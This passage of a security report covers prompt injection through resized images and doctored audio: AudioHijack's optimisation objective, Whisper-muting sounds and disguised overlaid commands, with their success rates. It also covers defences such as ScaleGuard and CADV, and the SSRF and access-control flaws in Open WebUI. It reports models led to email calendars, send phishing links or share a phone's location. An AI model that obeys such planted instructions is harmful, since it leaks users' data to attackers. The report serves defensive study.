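Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same family as the models Trail of Bits attacked in 2025, still followed more than half of the instructions in document images. The rates of zero for other models were measured with fixed wordings and don't show that those models are immune. When attackers could revise their wording after failures, the worst-case rate for document images rose from 0 to 17.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini and to 10.7 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

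The same researchers gave six models pairs of contradictory instructions, one as text and one in a picture. The models were between 2 and 300 times more likely to follow the text, but when the only instruction was in the picture, they followed it nearly every time. Someone who uploads a picture with no question, or a vague one, may therefore be more exposed than someone who asks for something specific.

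An attacker also benefits from guessing the user's question. Liu and colleagues found that repeating the question in the planted command raised the command's success rate against Qwen3-VL-8B by 18 to 30 percentage points, depending on the type of question and whether the command arrived as text or as an image. Some questions are easy to guess. For example, a user who uploads a photograph of a receipt is likely to ask for the total.

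### Can a platform close the gap?

Quiring and colleagues recommend that platforms either shrink images by area averaging, which gives every pixel in a block the same weight, or first apply a filter that replaces the pixels the shrinking method relies on with values typical of their surroundings. To control that filter, an attacker would have to change about half the pixels in each neighbourhood, which leaves visible marks. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports that software can also reliably detect attacks that change the entire downscaled image, even when the attacker knows about the detector.

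Trail of Bits doesn't consider the choice of method a robust defence, because attacks aren't limited to the three methods it studied. Zhao and colleagues' results support this, since 67 per cent of their attacks succeeded with area averaging and 68 per cent without it. Their hidden words are made of broad patches of light and dark, which survive averaging, whereas Anamorpher's depend on particular pixels. A safer method is still worth using because it is easy to adopt and blocks the attack that researchers have demonstrated on real products.

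Trail of Bits' preferred fix is for platforms to limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. This removes the mismatch only if no later step resizes the image, so a platform that rents its model from another company must know whether that company does so. The limit would also annoy users. A typical phone photograph is about 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, so many people would have to shrink their pictures before uploading them. But they could then see the smaller version, including any text that resizing had revealed.

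If a platform does shrink pictures, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the copy that the model will receive, including in command-line tools and APIs. In the calendar demonstration, a preview would have shown the instructions before the model acted. The preview has to be made after the last resizing step, and someone has to look at it. It is reasonable to expect this when a person uploads one photograph, but not when a platform processes thousands of invoices overnight or an assistant retrieves a picture from an email by itself. Users who check the preview may still miss text that the model can read, because software can detect text too faint for people to see.

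Zhao and colleagues propose ScaleGuard, software that does some of this checking by comparing the large picture with nine smaller copies, made at three sizes by three methods. It rejects the picture if text consistently appears in the small copies but not in the large one. In a test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ScaleGuard cut the attack success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 per cent. After the attackers had one chance to adapt, it cut the rate from 42.5 to 15.0 per cent on a separate set of pictures. It rejected none of 70 harmless pictures in the first test, but with so small a sample, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 4 per cent. ScaleGuard has to examine ten versions of every picture, and the researchers don't report how long that takes.

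None of these checks helps if the instruction is visible at full size but the user overlooks it, for instance in the small print of a photographed poster. Trail of Bits therefore considers its strongest defence to be requiring the user's confirmation before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action. This requirement would have given the user a chance to stop the calendar theft whether or not the picture had been resized. It would not stop a hidden line from changing the total that the assistant reports for a receipt, because the assistant doesn't need confirmation to give an answer.

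## Hidden instructions in audio

Audio can also carry instructions that the user misses and the model follows. How an attacker hides them depends on how the platform handles speech. If a language model receives a transcript from a speech recogniser, any words in that transcript can act as instructions. A signal that people don't recognise as speech can also steer an audio-language model. Researchers call both attacks audio prompt injection. Flaws in upload features and oversized recordings that exhaust a server's memory are separate problems that ordinary software fixes can solve.

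### When the platform writes a transcript

The simplest attack on a chain uses ordinary speech. Someone leaves a voicemail or joins a recorded meeting and speaks a sentence meant for the assistant. The recogniser transcribes it correctly, and the language model receives it as text, as it would a line planted in a document. The caller needs only a phone number. Anyone who played the recording would hear the sentence, but people often ask for a summary to avoid listening.

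A transcript can also lose information that would help the platform judge the sentence. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of voice-agent security, separates the questions of who spoke, whether that person was addressing the assistant, and whether they may request the action. A plain transcript doesn't establish any of these. If the platform puts transcribed speech in the chat's input field, which is meant for the user's own words, a bystander's words can end up there. However, the user can read the transcript before sending it, and the operator can run the same filters on it as on any other text.

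Attackers can also target the recogniser. By 2018 researchers could alter a recording so that a recogniser wrote a sentence of their choice. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, instead made OpenAI's Whisper write nothing. Whisper ends every transcript with a special token. For each of eight versions of Whisper, the researchers found a 0.64-second sound that made this token the most likely first output, so Whisper stopped before writing a word. When they played these sounds before speech that they hadn't used in the search, between 97.8 and 99.7 per cent of the transcripts were empty.

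Someone could use this attack to get hate speech past a moderation system that reads transcripts. The attack failed mostly on longer clips. Whisper processes a recording in 30-second segments, so one burst at the start of an hour-long meeting would probably remove only the first segment from the transcript.

Wong and Shen found in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) that a sound about a quarter as strong and 0.4 seconds long could still mute two of Whisper's smallest models. But a sound made for one model had no effect on the other. The one for the larger model emptied 95 per cent of its transcripts and none of the smaller model's, so an attacker has to know which version a platform runs. A filter that removes high frequencies weakened the attack, while a type of compression common in telephone systems did not. Most of these results come from single runs, and the researchers didn't test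 a sound designed to survive the filter.

Attacks on transcription can still work when the audio is played aloud. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes a test in which a loudspeaker played altered speech to smartphones in a room. The word error rate was 78.23 per cent, compared with 7.45 per cent for unaltered speech played the same way. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. The phones faced the loudspeaker and the volume never changed, which favoured the attack. The rate also counts errors of any kind, and scrambling a transcript is easier than making it contain a chosen command. According to *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026), people can typically hear the altered signal in attacks that work through the air.

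### Searching for a sound that steers the model

An attacker who has a copy of an audio-language model can change a recording slightly, check whether a chosen reply has become more likely, and repeat this thousands of times. The attacker can choose the changes using the same calculus that developers use to train the model, which shows whether raising or lowering each point in the recording would make the reply more likely.

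In outline, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[L(x+\delta,\,c,\,r)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original recording, $r$ is the reply the attacker wants, and $c$ is a user's request drawn from a sample $C$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over those requests. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small, as a rough substitute for keeping it hard to hear. The loss $L$ is high when the model is unlikely to give the reply:

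$$L(x+\delta,\,c,\,r)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(r_t\mid x+\delta,\,c,\,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

where $r_1,\dots,r_T$ are the tokens of the reply and $P$ is the probability the model gives to each one after the tokens before it. Suppose the reply has ten tokens. If the model gives each a probability of 0.5, it will produce the whole reply about once in 1,000 attempts. If the attacker can raise each probability to 0.99, it will do so about 90 per cent of the time.

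### A recording that works whatever the user asks

An attacker who plants a recording doesn't usually know what the user will ask about it. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AudioHijack, an attack designed to work without that knowledge. The altered recording makes the model begin its answer with the attacker's instruction, for example by agreeing to email the user's calendar to someone. The model then continues from its own words and carries out the instruction as if the user had given it. The recording contains no hidden spoken sentence, so the attack can work even on models that don't follow spoken commands.

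The full objective adds two terms to the average loss, $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{total}=\mathcal{L}_{adv}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{pen}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{att}$$

Noise added to a recording tends to sound electronic, so the researchers altered the recording with short filters that imitate a room's echo. The penalty $\mathcal{L}_{pen}$ replaces the fixed limit on the change and grows as the altered recording moves away from the same recording with a natural echo. The term $\mathcal{L}_{att}$ applies when the model gives the recording too little attention compared with the rest of its input, including the user's request. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were 1 and 50.

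On Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, recordings tuned by averaging over many requests succeeded more than 77 per cent of the time. Recordings tuned to a single request succeeded with other requests 18 to 65 per cent of the time, depending on the goal and on whether the search included the attention term.

The researchers tested 13 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and Gemma-3n. They used 15-second recordings and tested each target reply on 100 requests not used in the search. The target replies claimed that the audio was empty, refused to help, gave false information, included a phishing link or changed the assistant's persona. Average success rates for these five goals ranged from 84 to 94 per cent, except on SpeechGPT, where they ranged from 15 to 42 per cent. SpeechGPT represents sound with only 1,000 different tokens, which probably gave the search fewer options.

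Three of the models could use tools. The attack made them run web searches, download files, or look up calendar entries and email them out, with average success rates of 79 to 96 per cent. The calendar theft worked 95 per cent of the time on Ultravox-v5 and 83 per cent on Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59 per cent on Voxtral-Mini, which often prompted the user for confirmation before sending the email.

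Chen and colleagues then sent recordings they had made using their own copies of the models to three hosted voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. The table gives the success rates.

| Goal | Microsoft: Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral: Voxtral Mini | Mistral: Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim the audio is empty | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
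| Give false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Deliver a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Change the persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates are for recordings that had already succeeded on the local copies, so a newly made recording would succeed somewhat less often. The first two services also run models that anyone can download, or close relatives of such models. Voxtral Small shares its audio encoder with Voxtral Mini but has a different language model, and the attack worked less well on it. The results are therefore strong evidence that platforms built on open models are at risk, but much weaker evidence about services whose developers keep the weights private. The researchers defined the tools themselves, so no real mailbox was at risk.

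The attack is less effective on longer recordings. With a 15-second altered segment, Gemma-3n's output described the audio as empty 97 per cent of the time for one-minute recordings and 58 per cent for ten-minute recordings. Doubling the segment to 30 seconds raised the ten-minute figure to 89 per cent. Searching for the 15-second segment took between half an hour and two hours on two graphics cards, so making one working recording would require little computing time.

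The claim that people can't hear the change is less well supported. The researchers didn't test it with listeners and relied on software measures of sound quality. They also compared each altered recording with an echoing version of the original, so their measures don't count the echo itself. A listener might notice an echo like that of a bathroom, though few people would suspect an attack.

The researchers gave the models audio files directly, so the experiment doesn't show whether the signal would survive being played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. This matters a great deal for an assistant listening in a room, though little when a user uploads a podcast or recorded call.

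### Commands overlaid on live speech

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, studied an attacker in the same room who plays a command while the user is talking to an assistant. The attacker records an ordinary spoken command, disguises it, and boosts the sound so that the model can detect it beneath the user's voice. The attacker has no copy of the model and doesn't search for an adversarial signal. The command starts with a phrase announcing that the task has changed, which makes the model more likely to treat it as the newer instruction.

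The researchers compared ten ways to disguise a command. Some moved the command to frequencies above human hearing, others made it resemble noise, and the rest used fast speech, a dialect or a foreign language. The researchers digitally mixed the commands with users' requests and gave the mixed audio to 11 models with access to simulated tools. Another language model helped judge which instruction each model had followed. The table gives average success rates across the models, with and without CADV, a defence the researchers designed.

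| Disguise | No defence | With CADV |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic carrier (DolphinAttack) | 81.6% | 34.0% |
| Pulses | 75.5% | 25.1% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| High frequency | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 18.8% |
| Noise texture | 49.0% | 6.2% |
| Changed speed | 42.3% | 20.4% |
| Scrambled frequencies | 33.0% | 2.3% |
| Inverted frequencies | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Whisper | 5.8% | 0.6% |

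Across all ten disguises, Gemini 3 Pro followed the planted command most often, 69.1 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite least often, 27.0 per cent. GPT-4o's audio version followed it 49.6 per cent of the time. Flash-Lite's low figure isn't good evidence of security, because a model that struggles to carry out spoken requests will also struggle to carry out an attacker's. Even without an attack, Flash-Lite completed only 42 per cent of users' requests, compared with 93 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

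The rate for the ultrasonic carrier was measured on computer-made mixtures, so it is a poor guide to how well the attack works in a room. Speech models commonly receive sound at 16,000 samples a second, which can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz, far below ultrasound. DolphinAttack works because a strong ultrasonic signal distorts inside a real microphone and leaves a copy of the command at ordinary speech frequencies.

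The researchers also played sounds through the air. At half a metre, the average success rate fell from 69 per cent with the source directly in front of the device to 28 per cent at a right angle. In a small test of foreign-language commands at two to five metres, the attack succeeded in 10 of 12 combinations of distance and model.

They then attacked a commercial product, the Doubao AI Smartphone, whose assistant can operate other apps. In one demonstration, a hidden command made the phone share the user's live location and text the link to the attacker. In tests with 20 volunteers, few noticed the inaudible commands, and about 60 per cent of those commands succeeded. Pulses often worked but were easy to notice. People tended to notice the voice in dialect commands but not understand it, though this would depend heavily on who was listening.

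All the volunteers came from the researchers' own laboratory. The ultrasonic attack also needed a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker, which would be hard to use unnoticed in most offices, whereas playing a foreign-language command requires only a phone.

Even a command that nobody notices can leave a clue, because the model often fails to do what the user asked. In the computer-made mixtures, the models completed the user's task 76 per cent of the time without an attack and 25 per cent with one. Someone who asked about the weather and got no answer might check what the phone had done instead, but it might already have sent the link.

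### Detecting the attack

Warning the model about hidden instructions did little against AudioHijack. When Chen and colleagues added a warning and examples to Voxtral-Mini's prompt, the attack's success rates fell by less than 7 percentage points for most goals. Asking the model to check its own answer caught 28 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of harmless cases. This check almost never caught false claims that the audio was empty, since such a claim looks like an ordinary failure. Comparing the model's output before and after distorting the sound, for example by filtering or resampling it, also detected the attack poorly.

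A better method measured how the model divided its attention between the recording and the user's request. It caught 93 per cent of the attacks, and 98 per cent of its alarms were correct. But when the researchers made recordings that drew less of the model's attention, it caught only 69 per cent, and the change lowered the attack's success rate by no more than 10 points. Like RevPRAG's check for poisoned passages, this method suits only operators who run the model themselves.

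CADV, the defence against overlaid commands, doesn't need access to the model's internals. It separates the recording into two tracks and checks whether the second is loud enough to matter, comes from a different voice and contains a meaningful command. If all three are true, it blocks the request. It reduced the attacks' average success rate across the ten disguises from 49 to about 14 per cent. It also did better than two defences that only changed the prompt, in a test on one model.

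CADV can block harmless requests when other people are talking in the background. When Liu and colleagues added background recordings to harmless requests, CADV blocked at most 1.5 per cent of them with noise from a station, street, bus or park, but 14 per cent with cafeteria noise and 35 per cent with noise from an office meeting. A meeting assistant that rejected a third of legitimate requests would be unusable. Asking the user to confirm would be less disruptive than blocking, but users may stop reading the questions if they see them often. An attacker could also weaken the comparison CADV depends on by cloning the user's voice.

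### Laboratory evidence and everyday products

Researchers carried out all these attacks themselves on real products, the hosted models and the Doubao phone, and neither experiment documents a criminal use. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could target ChatGPT's recording feature or Zoom's AI Companion through a participant's own microphone, but they tested neither and acknowledge that they didn't examine complete platforms or devices. Wang and colleagues write that studies of whole voice agents "remain limited", and their survey relies partly on tests of single components. There is especially little evidence on attacks that start with speech and lead to a harmful action several steps later.

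The danger to meeting summaries and voicemail is therefore mostly inferred from experiments on other systems. The inference is fairly strong for a plainly spoken instruction in a chain, because the language model receives it as ordinary text, and many experiments show models following instructions planted in text. Criminals would probably try this attack before an optimised signal, because it needs no special equipment or copy of the model. How often it would work depends on the model and on what the assistant can do.

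## Open WebUI: flaws in one platform's retrieval, speech and image endpoints

Most of the attacks described so far worked by influencing what a model wrote, but attackers can also target the ordinary code around the model. Open WebUI, the self-hosted chat platform that handled the supplier's contract earlier, offers retrieval, speech and image services through endpoints, which are server addresses that each accept one type of request. The public record of flaws in its code is unusually detailed. The code itself is public, and the maintainers publish advisories for the vulnerabilities they accept, so outsiders can follow a flaw through several attempted repairs. They can't do this with Copilot because Microsoft changes it on its own servers.

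### Who could use these flaws

Open WebUI's *Security Policy* describes an application for a single organisation, in which users log in before they reach any data and administrators have full control of the system. An attacker must log in to exploit any of the flaws below, but an ordinary user's account is enough. Registering doesn't always give a stranger access, because new accounts can start as "pending" until an administrator approves them.

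An attacker could still be an employee, a contractor or someone with a stolen password. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Open-Webui package* also lists a few flaws that needed no account. One endpoint let anyone who could reach the server make it compute an embedding, which costs the operator money if an outside company runs the embedding model. The login page also revealed which email addresses had accounts, because it took about 180 milliseconds to answer a login attempt for a real account and about 5 for one that didn't exist.

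### Checking one address and fetching another

Open WebUI fetches web pages at users' request and returns their text, which exposes it to SSRF. An attacker could make the server send requests to databases and administration pages on the company's private network. On a rented cloud machine, the server can usually also reach a metadata service, which gives temporary credentials to programs on that machine.

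The platform therefore has to refuse internal addresses. This is difficult because one submitted address can lead to dozens of connections, and the platform has to check the address each connection actually uses. The table lists six flaws, ordered by the version that fixed each one.

| Fixed in | Identifier | What the platform checked | What it could still contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6.27 | CVE-2026-56399 | The submitted address | An internal address, through a redirect |
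| 0.6.37 | CVE-2025-65958 | Nothing | Any address |
| 0.9.0 | CVE-2026-45331 | Most addresses in the older IPv4 format | Internal addresses in the newer IPv6 format |
| 0.9.5 | CVE-2026-45401 | The submitted address | An internal address, through redirects in several pieces of code |
| 0.9.6 | CVE-2026-54018 | The submitted address | An internal address, through redirects in a browser |
| 0.11.0 | CVE-2026-70479 | The page that the browser opened | Anything that the page's scripts requested |

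A redirect is a reply that sends the requesting program to a different address. An attacker can submit a harmless-looking public address that redirects to an internal one. OSV's *CVE-2026-56399* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes this flaw in the endpoint that reads web pages.

According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1726* (2026), the same endpoint passed the address a user supplied to the fetching code without any check in all versions up to 0.6.36. This is hard to reconcile with the previous flaw, because a redirect would have had no check to bypass. Open WebUI did have an address check by September 2024, when a researcher reported a flaw in it. Most likely, some requests to this endpoint reached the fetching code by a route that skipped the check.

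The advisory for CVE-2025-65958 warns of a full takeover of the operator's cloud account. That is the worst case, since the stolen credentials carry only the permissions the operator gave that server. Amazon's newer metadata service also requires a token that a simple page fetch doesn't supply, and two of the later advisories specify the older service.

Open WebUI's check for private IPv6 addresses never worked. GCVE's *GHSA-4V7R-F4W8-8972* (2026) explains that Open WebUI used a software library to check whether an address was private, but the library didn't offer that option for IPv6 and returned an error. Python counts this error as "false", and Open WebUI's code treated that result as meaning the address wasn't private. Every IPv6 address therefore passed, and a user could also get an internal IPv4 address through by writing it in IPv6 form.

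A single test with an internal IPv6 address would have exposed the mistake, but tests with public addresses would not, because those are supposed to pass. Dor Konis of GE Vernova reported the flaw on 11 September 2024, and the advisory appeared 20 months later, on 14 May 2026.

### The same redirect in several places

*Open WebUI Multiple Vulnerabilities*, a March 2026 report by the security company Tenable, describes another redirect flaw. Tenable's researchers asked Open WebUI to read an internal address belonging to Ollama, a program that runs language models on the operator's own machines, and the platform blocked the request. They then submitted a public address that redirected to the same internal address, and the platform returned Ollama's reply.

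The fix for CVE-2025-65958 had dealt with redirects in one piece of fetching code, but this request went through another. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2755* (2026) lists five such pieces of code, including the one already fixed, and credits a different person with finding each. The flaw arose because the libraries that Open WebUI used follow redirects by default. The easiest piece to exploit handled pictures in chat messages, so a user only had to send a message containing a picture's web address.

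The maintainers fixed these in version 0.9.5 but missed at least one other instance. GitLab lists the same flaw in 0.9.5, in the code that downloads a profile picture when someone logs in through an outside account.

Redirects were also a problem when Open WebUI loaded pages in a browser. Operators can replace the default page loader with Playwright, a tool that controls a real browser, to read pages that show their text only after a script has run. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2743* (2026) explains that Open WebUI checked the submitted address and then passed it to the browser, which followed any redirect by itself. The advisory recommended intercepting and checking every request the browser made.

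Version 0.9.6 intercepted the browser's requests but checked only those for whole pages. OSV's *CVE-2026-70479* (2026) dates the resulting flaw to that version. A page could contain a script that requested an internal address, and the browser would send the request unchecked. Open WebUI then returned the text of the finished page, including the internal reply, to the user. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-70479* describes the repair in 0.11.0, which checks every intercepted request and every redirect. The repair also blocks service workers and WebSocket connections, which the interception had never covered.

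In these advisories, the attacker is a logged-in user. Someone without an account could in principle have put the same kind of script on a web page, and an innocent user's Open WebUI search that returned the page could then have triggered the requests. The replies would have gone to that user, though, unless the script could also send them elsewhere.

### Names and disguised addresses

To connect to a host name such as example.com, the server must first look up the name's numerical address, and whoever owns the name controls the answer. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54020* (2026) explains that Open WebUI looked up the name once for its check and again to connect. An attacker could answer with a public address the first time and an internal one the second, a trick called DNS (domain name system) rebinding. Version 0.11.0 fixed this for ordinary fetches. Fetches through the Playwright browser had the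 same flaw until version 0.11.1, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-87996* (2026).

Even when Open WebUI checked the right address, it could also mistake an internal address for a public one. From version 0.9.0, it relied on Python's standard library to classify whether an address was reachable from the public internet. Some networks have a NAT64 gateway, which lets IPv6 machines reach IPv4 machines by packing the IPv4 address inside an IPv6 address. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3645* (2026) reports that an internal address packed this way passed all three of the platform's checks because the outer address counts as public. The gateway would then deliver the request to the internal machine. The researcher tested this with a simulated gateway. Networks without a NAT64 gateway were not affected.

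Every virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud can reach the underlying platform through a particular address. The standard library also classes this address as public, so it passed the check too. Both classifications were correct, but the operator needs to know where a request will end up, which depends partly on the network.

Operators can add their own list of forbidden hosts. Rapid7, a security company, reports that before version 0.10.0 the platform compared this list with the whole web address. Text after the host name could therefore affect whether the address was blocked.

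### Reading and changing someone else's knowledge base

Tenable also found that a user could read another user's private knowledge base (CVE-2026-45398). The researchers first requested the knowledge base through its management endpoint, and Open WebUI correctly denied access. They then named the same knowledge base in a search sent to the retrieval endpoint, which returned matching passages and the names of the source files.

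The retrieval endpoint's permission check recognised collections of personal memories and individual files by the prefixes in their names. Knowledge bases had only a long random identifier with no such prefix, so the check let requests for them through. An attacker needed to know the identifier, which is too long to guess, but people don't treat identifiers as secrets. Someone who had lost access to a knowledge base might still have its identifier in their browser history, for example.

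The endpoints that add content had the same gap, so an attacker could insert passages into someone else's knowledge base or overwrite it. The poisoning experiments described earlier assumed this kind of access. In Open WebUI, any user with a knowledge base's identifier had it, even if the owner had not shared the knowledge base with anyone.

Tenable submitted its report on 26 March 2026, and the maintainers published the advisory and the fix, version 0.9.5, by 10 May. Other routes to the same data remained open. GitLab's list describes several, including these:

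- A user with permission only to read a knowledge base could add files to it, by naming it in the details sent with an upload.
- When Open WebUI used the Milvus vector database in a mode that stores many collections together, a user could get round the permission check with a crafted collection name.
- The search tool that the model uses could return knowledge bases the user had no right to see. The platform correctly worked out what the user could read and passed this to the vector database as a filter, but most of the supported databases ignored the filter.

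Files stored in Open WebUI were exposed in a similar way. According to *CVE-2026-54009 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the chat endpoint accepted a file's identifier in place of an image URL and didn't check who owned the file. A user could have another person's file sent to the model and then ask about the file's contents. Version 0.9.6 fixed this flaw.

These flaws are more worrying together than their individual severity suggests, because retrieval creates many ways to reach the same text. A user can open a document, search it, attach it to a chat, or have the model look it up, and each route needs its own check unless they all pass through a shared one. The ignored filter shows that a shared check also needs to be tested against every database the platform supports. None of these flaws required an attack on the model, and even a model that perfectly resisted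 prompt injection would still have answered from the stolen file.

### Trusting the name of an audio file

When someone uploads a recording, their browser sends a file name with the audio. The sender can change that name to anything, and Open WebUI used parts of it in three unsafe ways.

Rapid7 describes the most serious of these flaws, CVE-2026-44565. Before version 0.6.10, Open WebUI saved each uploaded audio file under the filename supplied with it, which allowed path traversal to any folder where the server program could write. An attacker who can overwrite a program's files can sometimes run code on the server, depending on which files the server program can change.

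CVE-2026-28786 concerned only the file's extension, the part after the last dot. By then, the transcription endpoint gave each file a random name but kept the sender's extension. GCVE's *GHSA-VVXM-VXMR-624H* (2026) explains that the extension could contain slashes, which the operating system treats as folder separators. Because no folder with that random name existed, the server couldn't save the file and returned the full error message, which included the location of its data folder. An attacker could learn that location but couldn't read or write any files.

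Two other upload features in Open WebUI already removed folder names before using a file name, and the transcription endpoint was the only one that didn't. Version 0.8.6 fixed the leak.

The sender still chose the file's extension, which allowed CVE-2026-45315. An attacker could make a file that was both a valid recording and a web page, and give it a web page's extension. Open WebUI accepted it as audio and saved it. When another user opened the file's address, the server labelled it by its extension, so the browser treated it as a web page and ran any script inside. Rapid7 notes that the permission to upload audio was on by default. The attacker had to persuade someone to open the link, but it would have looked trustworthy because it led to the company's own Open WebUI server.

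Such a script can use the victim's login to act as them within Open WebUI. If the victim is an administrator, the script could take over the server, because administrators can install add-ons that run any code. Version 0.9.3 fixed the flaw.

These three attacks did not involve the speech recogniser or depend on the sound in the recordings. The server could have prevented them by detecting each file's type and then choosing the name and extension itself.

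### Probing the network and spending the operator's money

Open WebUI can edit an image according to a written request. The user can upload the image or give a web address from which the server fetches it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34225* (2026) describes a flaw in versions up to 0.7.2, which did not restrict this address.

GitLab calls this SSRF "blind" because the attacker couldn't read the internal service's reply and could only tell whether the request had failed. Programs accept connections at numbered ports, so an attacker could still map the network by trying one port after another and noting which requests succeed. This would show which internal services exist, which helps in planning a further attack, but it would reveal none of their data. GitLab gives the flaw a CVSS score of 4.3, while OSV gives 8.5 to two of the SSRF flaws that returned internal replies.

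GitLab's entry listed no fixed version in July 2026, but the database may have been out of date. The advisory on the broken IPv6 check, published in May, lists image editing among the features that already used the address check. Later versions therefore probably had some protection, although the redirect and IPv6 flaws left it incomplete.

The other image flaw was a missing permission check. Image editing usually depends on an outside company or a separate server, such as one running ComfyUI, whose credentials the administrator stores in Open WebUI. Administrators can turn image editing off for everyone and deny individual users permission to generate images. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59227* (2026), the other three ways of editing or generating images enforced these settings, but the direct editing endpoint required only a logged-in account.

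Any user who sent a request to that endpoint could therefore edit images at the operator's expense. Open WebUI acted as a confused deputy by using the administrator's credentials on the user's behalf, without revealing them. The flaw affected versions from 0.8.11 until 0.10.0.

This flaw also scored 4.3. CVSS measures harm to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data and services, but not financial loss. The score could badly understate the cost to an operator with a small budget and an expensive image provider.

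GitLab's list includes a similar flaw in image generation. The interface hid the feature from users without permission, but they could still generate images by sending a chat request for them directly to the server.

### The maintainers' side

Open WebUI's maintainers argue that many reports against the platform aren't vulnerabilities. They hold administrators responsible for their own actions and reject reports that depend on an administrator installing malicious code. The platform's add-ons run code on the server by design, so the maintainers don't consider that ability a flaw.

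Open WebUI's *Known & Accepted Risks* similarly treats unpredictable model output as inherent to the technology. Prompt injection alone therefore doesn't count as a vulnerability, but Open WebUI accepts a report if the injection leads to data access, code execution or extra privileges through the platform's own code. This matches the British National Cyber Security Centre's advice to limit the damage a successful injection can do. An attack like EchoLeak would be hard to classify, because the model would use only data that an employee was allowed to read, but the interface would load the image that carried the data out of the company.

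The maintainers also object to how other organisations assign CVE identifiers. Their best-documented example is CVE-2024-8060, published in March 2025 by huntr, a platform run by the security company Protect AI that pays for vulnerability reports. Huntr claimed that a logged-in user could exploit path traversal in the transcription endpoint to overwrite important files and run programs with full control of the system. It gave a CVSS score of 8.1 and listed version 0.3.0 and all later versions as affected.

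Open WebUI's *CVE-2024-8060* (2026) explains why those versions weren't vulnerable. From 0.3.0, the server stored each recording under a random name in a fixed folder and kept only the extension from the original name. Moving up to a parent folder requires two dots, and the extension can't contain any because it is whatever follows the last dot. Version 0.2.5 and earlier did allow the traversal, but the maintainers removed it in June 2024, nine months before the CVE record appeared.

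The maintainers contacted huntr on 22 July 2026 and got no reply, so on 8 August they took the dispute to the CVE Program, which oversees the identifiers. The program opened a formal dispute on 12 August. Huntr agreed to withdraw the record the same day, and it was rejected on 13 August. The false record had stood for almost 17 months, and the maintainers hadn't contested it for the first 16.

The maintainers were right about every version the record named. Their reasoning about the file extension is also correct, but it covers only path traversal. The sender's control of the extension later caused both the leaked server path and the script disguised as a recording.

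Correcting the record would have been better than rejecting it entirely. Versions 0.2.5 and earlier had a real flaw, and an operator still running one of them would now find a rejected identifier and no advisory. The page that dismisses the record includes advice for those operators to upgrade. A corrected list of versions would have warned them and removed the false claim that other versions were affected.

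It is also unclear how CVE-2026-44565 fits the reported timeline. The maintainers say the transcription endpoint's path traversal ended at version 0.3.0, while Rapid7 describes a traversal through audio uploads that lasted until 0.6.10. Both can be true if the later flaw was in a different upload feature, but Rapid7's short description isn't detailed enough to tell.

### When other people publish the records

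Vulnerability databases can still show a CVE as active after it has been rejected. Open WebUI's *Rejected CVEs in Vulnerability Databases* (2026) counts 26 rejected records and reports how several databases displayed them on 30 October 2026. Positive Technologies still showed all 26 as active and Vulmon showed 20 as active, while Rapid7 had marked all 26 as rejected. A company whose security scanner relies on an outdated database could waste time on flaws that don't exist, or decide against Open WebUI because of them.

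The maintainers' dispute with VulnCheck, a company that can also assign CVE identifiers, was about real flaws. In late September 2026 the maintainers published 19 advisories and asked GitHub for identifiers. While those requests were pending, VulnCheck published its own records for all 19, and the maintainers say 16 of them credited the wrong people. GitHub then declined the maintainers' requests as duplicates. The copies in GitHub's database did not list the affected versions, so Dependabot, GitHub's automatic warning service, sent no alerts.

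Since then, the maintainers have waited for GitHub to assign an identifier before they publish an advisory, which adds about four weeks or more. Their reasons are understandable, but Open WebUI's code is public, so an attacker can compare a new version with the old one and work out what the maintainers fixed. An administrator who updates only after reading a security warning remains exposed for those extra weeks. The policy does give administrators who install every release promptly a chance to update before the details appear.

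### What 176 records show

Radical Notion, a site that aggregates vulnerability data, counted 176 published CVE records for Open WebUI since 2024, 171 of them from the last two years. The maintainers consider a visible history of advisories "evidence of active scrutiny" rather than of fragility.

They are right that the total alone is a poor measure of security, because, as with Copilot, it depends partly on how hard people look for flaws. If researchers find half of one project's 200 flaws and 5 per cent of another's 1,000, the safer project will have 100 advisories and the other only 50. Open WebUI is popular, anyone can read its code, and its maintainers report a very high volume of submissions, so researchers have probably found a larger share of its flaws than they would in an obscure or closed product.

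Counting rules also affect the total. The maintainers combined five redirect flaws under one identifier, but the whole series of address-checking failures has many identifiers. Their policy excludes flaws that they fixed before anyone reported them, which lowers the total. The total may also include some of the 26 records that their publishers later withdrew, which would raise it.

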